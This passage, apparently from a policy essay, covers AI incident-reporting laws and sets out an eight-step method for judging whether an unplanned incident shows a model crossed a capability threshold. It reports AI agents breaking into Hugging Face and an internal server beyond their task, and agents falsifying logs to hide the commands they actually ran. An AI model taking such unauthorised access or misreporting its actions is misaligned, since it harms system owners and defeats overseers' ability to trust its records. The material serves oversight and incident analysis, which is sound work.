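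The bill also may not cover internal models. It applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others, and a company could argue that this excludes a model it has never released. The bill also doesn't require anyone to reassess a model after an incident. Moran has also introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives, under which developers would report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce.

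### Enforcement so far

No penalty or official finding appears to have followed the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. When Nolan asked in February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

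Of the laws compared here, only California's was in force and enforceable when the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not begin enforcement, such as demanding information or access to models, until 2 August 2026, about three weeks later.

The strongest official action against a model in 2026 used export controls. On 12 June, Tom's Hardware reported, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers until 1 July. The department did not need to show that Anthropic had broken its framework or failed to report an incident.

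Outsiders may not learn whether a developer has reported anything. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first to require independent audits. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Such an auditor would have had to judge whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

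## Weighing an unplanned observation, step by step

An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework may have to deal with an unplanned event that doesn't fit the test results. Published guidance offers little help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how to design and run structured tests, but the document gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is worrying enough to require more safeguards.

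A developer can fill part of that gap with an eight-step procedure. The steps for preserving the record, identifying the model and replaying the event closely follow existing proposals. The steps for comparing the observation with the threshold's wording, discounting for selection and making a provisional classification are a synthesis based on cases from 2025 and 2026. The full sequence is untested.

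An invented case shows how the steps work. A developer's framework requires strong safeguards for any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Its newest model failed the tests for that level, but its assessors estimate a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold anyway. A month later, an agent running on the model gets stuck on a routine maintenance job and takes control of a well-defended internal server through a flaw that nobody knew about. Reviewers had picked this job for close inspection before it started.

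### 1. Preserve the record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep all inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffold, including the written reasoning. It also recommends keeping the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

Routine deletion is the most ordinary way to lose this evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. One of the Claude intrusions went unnoticed for about seven months. A 30-day limit would have erased the record of a similar event in customer traffic long before anyone looked. Repairs destroy evidence too. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it erased the agents' message board. After stopping the agent, staff should copy the affected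 systems before fixing them.

The agent may also have altered the record. METR estimated that in over 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more ambitious one might leave no trace in the transcript. Investigators can compare the transcript with logs on systems the agent couldn't reach.

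In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. Later that month, it reported that two researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Missing timestamps are a less dramatic problem, but without the order of events, nobody can tell which agent made a discovery and which ones copied it. The Hugging Face transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

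### 2. Identify the model and its configuration

Investigators need the exact version of the model, its settings and instructions, the tools it could use and the safeguards that were running. Ezell and colleagues add that developers should log the changes between versions, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the behaviour.

A product name doesn't identify the system behind an observation precisely enough. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters, so a failure by Fable 5 might show only that its classifiers worked. In July, critics who treated OpenAI's two models as one credited Sol with the research model's discoveries. Outsiders still can't tell which Claude model the 2025 espionage group used.

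Inside the company, staff tend to discover an error at this stage later, when they replay the event with the configuration they believe was used and the result looks nothing like the original. An earlier warning sign is that the logs contain identifiers for a model nobody has mentioned.

### 3. List the help it had

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the path to a harmful outcome as a ladder. An attacker starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise or access, and the model supplies others. CSIS wants evaluators to record what the attacker already had, which bottleneck the model removed and which human interventions remain.

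The same list works for an unplanned event, with two additions from the incidents of 2026: help from other agents and information that had leaked into the agent's surroundings. In the invented case, investigators find an engineer's notes among the agent's files. The notes identify the faulty component and suggest it might be unsafe.

Investigators can easily miss help if they rely on the agent's own account. The clearest sign of hidden help is that the agent goes straight to a flaw without searching for it. It may have learned where to look from another agent or an earlier session, and its transcript may not show this.

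Investigators can also count too many things as help. Real attackers use leaked credentials, ready-made scaffolds and many copies of a model, so these shouldn't reduce the weight of an event if the threshold is about what such attackers could do. An engineer's private notes do count as help, because few attackers would have them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that testing models one at a time can miss what an adversary could achieve by combining several with different strengths.

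### 4. Compare the event with the threshold's wording

Assessors should take the definition one phrase at a time.

| Phrase in the invented threshold | What investigators found | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | The software's maker had no earlier report of the flaw | Yes |
| Well-defended systems | The server was up to date and monitored, but the agent started with a staff account | Arguably |
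| Many systems | One server | No |
| Without human help | An engineer's notes identified the faulty component | Doubtful |

The event does not meet the definition of the threshold, mainly because it involved only one server. It is evidence about the model's ability, but it does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

The main danger at this step is that assessors decide what words like "many" or "well-defended" mean after they know what is at stake. They can reduce this danger by writing down their definitions beforehand. Some developers already do something similar for tests by fixing the methods and scoring criteria in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the result. The Forum calls this preregistration. It warns that assessors often discover a test's limits only while running it, so they need some freedom to revise their criteria. They can still record each change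 and the reason for it.

A double standard suggests that the developer has changed how it interprets the threshold. If it counts two targets as "many" in a test, as OpenAI may have done with Astra, it can't reasonably require a dozen when the evidence comes from an accident.

An event can also damage a rating without meeting the definition. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, and distinguish three types:

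- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a model doing what its rating implies it can't do.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by revealing that the test software cut runs short.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence intact but breaks its connection to the conclusion.

The Hugging Face break-in undercut part of OpenAI's case that Sol was below Critical, because VulnLMP had not tested whether a model could find easier targets for itself. When an event exposes a weakness in the tests, assessors should first reconsider the estimate they based on those tests. In the invented case, they would raise the 10% estimate before counting the break-in as evidence.

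### 5. Replay the event

The Claude replays showed that a single observation can badly mislead people about propensity. For a capability threshold, the most useful replay leaves out the help the agent had. The developer rebuilds the server in a sealed environment, deletes the engineer's notes and runs the agent again, perhaps 20 times. If the agent finds the flaw in six runs, it didn't need the notes. If it fails in all 20, the notes probably mattered, though its true success rate without them could still be as high as 14%.

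The developer should also run the agent with the notes in place. If it still can't reproduce the event, the copy probably differs from the original in some important way, or the first success was very lucky. Either way, the failures without the notes are weak evidence about whether the model needed them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR couldn't run the research model when it investigated the break-in, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Locking away a dangerous model is a sensible way to contain it, but investigators then can't replay the incident unless the developer makes an exception for them.

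METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The developer shouldn't leave the old rating in force all that time. It can make a first estimate from the record, classify the model provisionally and revise both when the replays are finished.

### 6. Update the estimate

As with saturated tests, assessors start with the odds that the model has crossed the threshold. They multiply these by the ratio of how likely the event is if the model is above the threshold to how likely it is if the model is below. Suppose the initial chance that the model has crossed is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that this kind of break-in would happen in ten of every million maintenance jobs if the model were above the threshold, and in one of every million if it were below. The ratio is ten, so the odds become 10 to 9, and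 the chance that the model has crossed rises to about 53%.

The engineer's notes change this, because they would help a weaker model too. If agents with such notes would break in 40 times per million jobs when the model is above the threshold and 20 times when it is below, the ratio is only two. The odds become 2 to 9, or a chance of about 18%.

**Selection.** These figures apply because reviewers picked the job before anyone knew the outcome. Events this rare are almost never found that way. They usually come to light because people or software searched an enormous number of interactions for something alarming, and a large enough search will find something whether the model is above or below the threshold.

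Let *a* be the rate of such events if the model is above the threshold and *b* the rate if it is below. When all that assessors know is that a search of *n* independent interactions turned up at least one event, the ratio is

[1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] / [1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ]

With the rates for an agent without notes, the ratio shrinks quickly as the search grows.

| Interactions searched | Ratio | Chance that the model has crossed |
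|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 42% |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 15% |
| 5 million | 1.01 | 10% |

Assessors need to know how the event came to their attention and how many other events could have. Without that number, they can't tell whether the anecdote has a likelihood ratio of ten or provides almost no evidence.

Counting events is much more informative than presenting the most striking one. In a million jobs, the developer would expect about ten break-ins from a model above the threshold and one from a model below it. Finding exactly five would be about 12 times more likely if the model were above the threshold, while finding exactly one would be about 800 times more likely if it were below. This works only if the search catches nearly every event and the assumed rates are roughly right. Developers seldom know whether either condition holds, and better detection can look like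 a rise in the behaviour.

Assessors can multiply the ratios for two pieces of evidence only if they are independent once the model's true level is known. If a second agent broke into a different server with no help, another ratio of ten would raise the chance from 53% to about 92%. If the second agent merely followed instructions that the first had left, its success would be about equally likely whatever the model's true level, and the chance would stay close to 53%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues make the same point more generally, that further evidence adds most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. Assessors also shouldn't count the original tests again, because the 10% already includes them.

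METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined METR's own tests, information from companies, red-teaming and published research, and grouped the findings under means, motive and opportunity. This grouping is useful because only means, the harmful actions a model could take, bears directly on a capability threshold. Evidence that a model had a motive to cheat, or that weak monitoring gave it the opportunity, belongs in the overall risk assessment but shouldn't raise the estimate of the model's ability.

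The arithmetic is unnecessary when a model below the threshold couldn't have produced the event. Suppose the agent had broken into a dozen well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, without help. This is the ability the threshold describes, so the rate *b* is zero, and the amount of searching doesn't weaken the evidence. The developer would only need to check that the record is accurate and that the event meets the threshold's wording. If both are true, it should classify the model as above the threshold, even if the model failed every test and somebody had to read a billion transcripts to find the event.

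### 7. Classify provisionally

If *M* is the cost of missing a crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm, acting is worthwhile when *p* · *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a threshold crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. This restates the earlier rule for precautionary safeguards.

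| Chance that the model has crossed | Expected cost of not acting | Expected cost of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before the event) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 18% (with heavy help) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 53% (with no help) | 4.7 | 0.5 |

Losses are measured in multiples of the loss from one false alarm. Before the event, the developer had no reason to prefer either choice. After the event, the developer should act even if the agent had a lot of help.

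The more harm an action would do if it proved unnecessary, the more likely it must be that the model has crossed the threshold before the action is justified. Extra monitoring might be worthwhile at a 1% chance if missing a crossing is 99 times as bad as installing the monitoring unnecessarily. If pausing training unnecessarily is as bad as missing a crossing, the chance must exceed 50% to justify a pause. The developer in the example could therefore justify a pause if the agent had no help, but might only tighten access and monitoring if it relied on the notes.

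Safety-case practice supports changing the classification before the investigation is over. In Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues apply, a claim counts as "unsupported" while there is a doubt about it that nobody has confirmed or refuted, and so does every claim that rests on it. The developer then can't rely on its earlier finding that the model is below the threshold, even though it hasn't shown that the model is above it.

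A provisional rating can become permanent because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it, or it can lapse quietly as a release date approaches. Both are more likely if nobody has set a review date or said what evidence would change the rating. The Forum recommends giving the final decision to named people with clear accountability, and describes separating them from the people who run the assessment. That separation protects the assessors from pressure to meet a deadline.

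### 8. Publish the reasons

*Safety cases for frontier AI* calls for developers to specify the conditions under which their safety argument holds. If they do, outsiders can tell whether a new event falls within those conditions. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also want developers to show that their argument agrees with information from elsewhere, and to explain any "surprise" where it doesn't. They want decision-makers to list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The team was able to apply the method to two trial scenarios, but hasn't yet tested whether it reveals how well a real decision-maker understands the case.

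The published account of an unplanned event should include the starting estimate, how each phrase in the threshold was interpreted, what help the model had, the size of the search, the replay results and any dissent. It can leave out the technical details of an attack. It is a poor sign if the account gives only a conclusion, or if a new system card repeats the old rating without mentioning the event.

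Companies also have legitimate secrets, and outsiders can't tell which omissions matter. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly solves this problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's findings, but METR could describe the scope of its work and state whether the redactions had affected anything important.

### Objections and replies

Many safety engineers would object to the invented probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view. Their own results partly support the sceptics. One small part of a safety case had seven components, and they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% for that part. They also had 50 copies of a language model play different experts and estimate how likely various doubts were to be justified. The averages varied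 little when they repeated the exercise, but copies of one model can agree and all be wrong.

A developer that refuses to use numbers still has to choose. If it accepts that missing a crossing is nine times as bad as acting unnecessarily, and it does nothing, it is acting as though the chance of a crossing were below 10%. It is better to use numbers and test whether the decision changes with different guesses. If the starting chance was anywhere from 2% to 20%, a ratio of ten gives a final chance of between 17% and 71%, so the developer should act. With a ratio of two, the range is 4% to 33%, and the decision depends on whether the starting chance was above about 5%. The assessors then know which number to argue about. They shouldn't treat the 53% as a measurement.

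The discounts for help and selection are meant to stop one vivid anecdote from overriding months of careful testing, and together they can leave an alarming story with almost no weight. But a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. The Forum advises developers to lean towards further assessment because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. Even a weak anecdote can therefore justify more tests, though it may not justify a new rating.

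The most serious objection is that a developer can use the procedure to explain an event away. The developer can exaggerate the help, choose a strict reading of "many" and claim that the event came from a vast search. In the invented case, changing the ratio from ten to two might spare the company a pause. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect developers to reason towards the conclusion they want, and recommend having other people look for flaws in the argument, first inside the company and then outside it. They mention a missile defence system whose external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly suggests having somebody build a counter-case to refute the claim.

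Outside challengers have their own incentives. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. A challenger who depends on the developer's goodwill for access is better than none, but a regulator or auditor with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to be tactful.
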